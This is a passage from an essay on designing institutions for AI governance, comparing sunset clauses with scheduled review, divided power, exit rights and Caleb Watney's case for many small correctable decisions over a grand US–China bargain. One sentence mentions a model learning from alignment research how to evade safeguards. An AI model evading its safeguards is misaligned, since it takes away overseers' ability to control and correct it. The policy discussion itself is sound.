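*Sunset clauses.* A law with a sunset clause expires unless legislators renew it. Thomas Jefferson thought every constitution should expire after 19 years, when, by his calculation, most of the adults alive at its adoption would be dead. Repeated votes make a law much less likely to last. If a treaty came up for renewal every ten years and had a 90% chance each time, it would have only a 14% chance of lasting 200 years. With renewal every 50 years, the chance would be 73%. Rivals can also prepare for a fixed expiry date, for example by stockpiling chips. Elkins and colleagues found that few countries have stayed democratic while replacing their constitutions often, and France is the main exception.

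Under *scheduled review*, the rules stay in force while people decide whether to change them. New York State asks its voters every 20 years whether to hold a convention to revise its constitution, and they have said no every time since 1957. Scheduled review is much less destabilizing than a sunset clause. But it can become a formality, and if people take it seriously, they may reopen compromises that were preventing conflict.

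Dividing power makes it harder for one person or faction to capture an institution, but it can also make the institution unable to act. In Poland from the 17th century, a single member of parliament could end a session and cancel everything it had passed. Reforms became almost impossible, and in 1795 the neighbouring powers took the last of Poland's territory. An AI regulator that needed every member's consent to tighten a limit could likewise be unable to respond to a new danger.

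A right to exit protects members from an institution that has gone bad, and the threat of departures gives its leaders a reason to listen. But the members who most need restraining may be the first to leave. North Korea, for example, announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003. An AI treaty could require several years' notice and keep inspectors in place until the notice period ends. A longer notice period would make other countries safer, but it would also make the right less useful to a country trying to escape a tyrannical institution.

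The choice between a sunset clause and scheduled review depends on whether it would be worse to keep a rule too long or to lose it by accident. Sunset clauses suit emergency powers, such as the power to search laboratories, because governments tend to keep such powers after the emergency has passed. Scheduled review suits the limits on AI, since a limit that lapsed by accident could start a race. Using both carries a risk, because the limits would mean little if the powers to look for violations expired. Legislators could reduce that risk by having different powers expire in different years.

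### One founding settlement or many small decisions?

Plan A and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's treaty both begin with a grand bargain between the US and China. In *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions*, Caleb Watney doubts that any master plan will work. Watney runs public policy at Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, and is hiring people to strengthen the institutions that will have to deal with AI.

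One of his reasons is that experts keep changing their minds about what is safe. He writes that two or three years ago, AI safety researchers generally wanted developers to train models on alignment research, so that the models would understand what people wanted. Many now want to leave this research out of the training data, because a model could learn from it how to evade safeguards. A treaty based on the earlier view would have required the wrong practice.

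Watney therefore wants institutions that notice and correct their mistakes. He suggests a board to investigate AI accidents and near misses, and a reserve of engineers whom the government can quickly clear for secret work. He also wants proper funding for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, which he says would need only about $84 million a year. And he wants experts to draft laws in advance, because governments often do nothing for years and then act all at once. The US, for example, set up both NASA and the research agency DARPA within a year of the Soviet launch of Sputnik.

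His title comes from a 1955 essay by the mathematician John von Neumann on how humanity could survive nuclear weapons and other dangerous technology. Von Neumann rejected the obvious grand solutions, such as banning the technology or abolishing war, and expected most first guesses about new political arrangements to be wrong.

The Bretton Woods agreement offers some support to both sides. In 1944, representatives of 44 nations agreed to fix exchange rates and created the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. Weyl and colleagues credit the agreement with laying the foundations of the postwar boom. The system of fixed exchange rates collapsed in the early 1970s, but the two institutions took on other work and still exist. They lasted because governments could drop a central rule without closing them, as Watney would hope. But creating them took a grand bargain, and governments may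 be willing to make one only after a disaster.

Small decisions work well when people can undo the bad ones. If each of 100 decisions had a 1% chance of causing an irreversible catastrophe, the chance of avoiding catastrophe would be 37%. Watney acknowledges that the nuclear system he admires twice depended on the judgment of a single Soviet officer. He accepts that some moments may call for decisive action, and wants institutions to keep mistakes fixable.

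A treaty could forbid a few irreversible steps, such as launching superintelligence without its members' consent, and let a technical body adjust everything else. Limits on training are an obvious example, since better algorithms can make any fixed number obsolete within a few years. Companies and governments that wanted looser limits would then pressure the technical body instead of trying to change the treaty, so the body's members would need long terms, secure funding and a duty to publish the reasons for their decisions.
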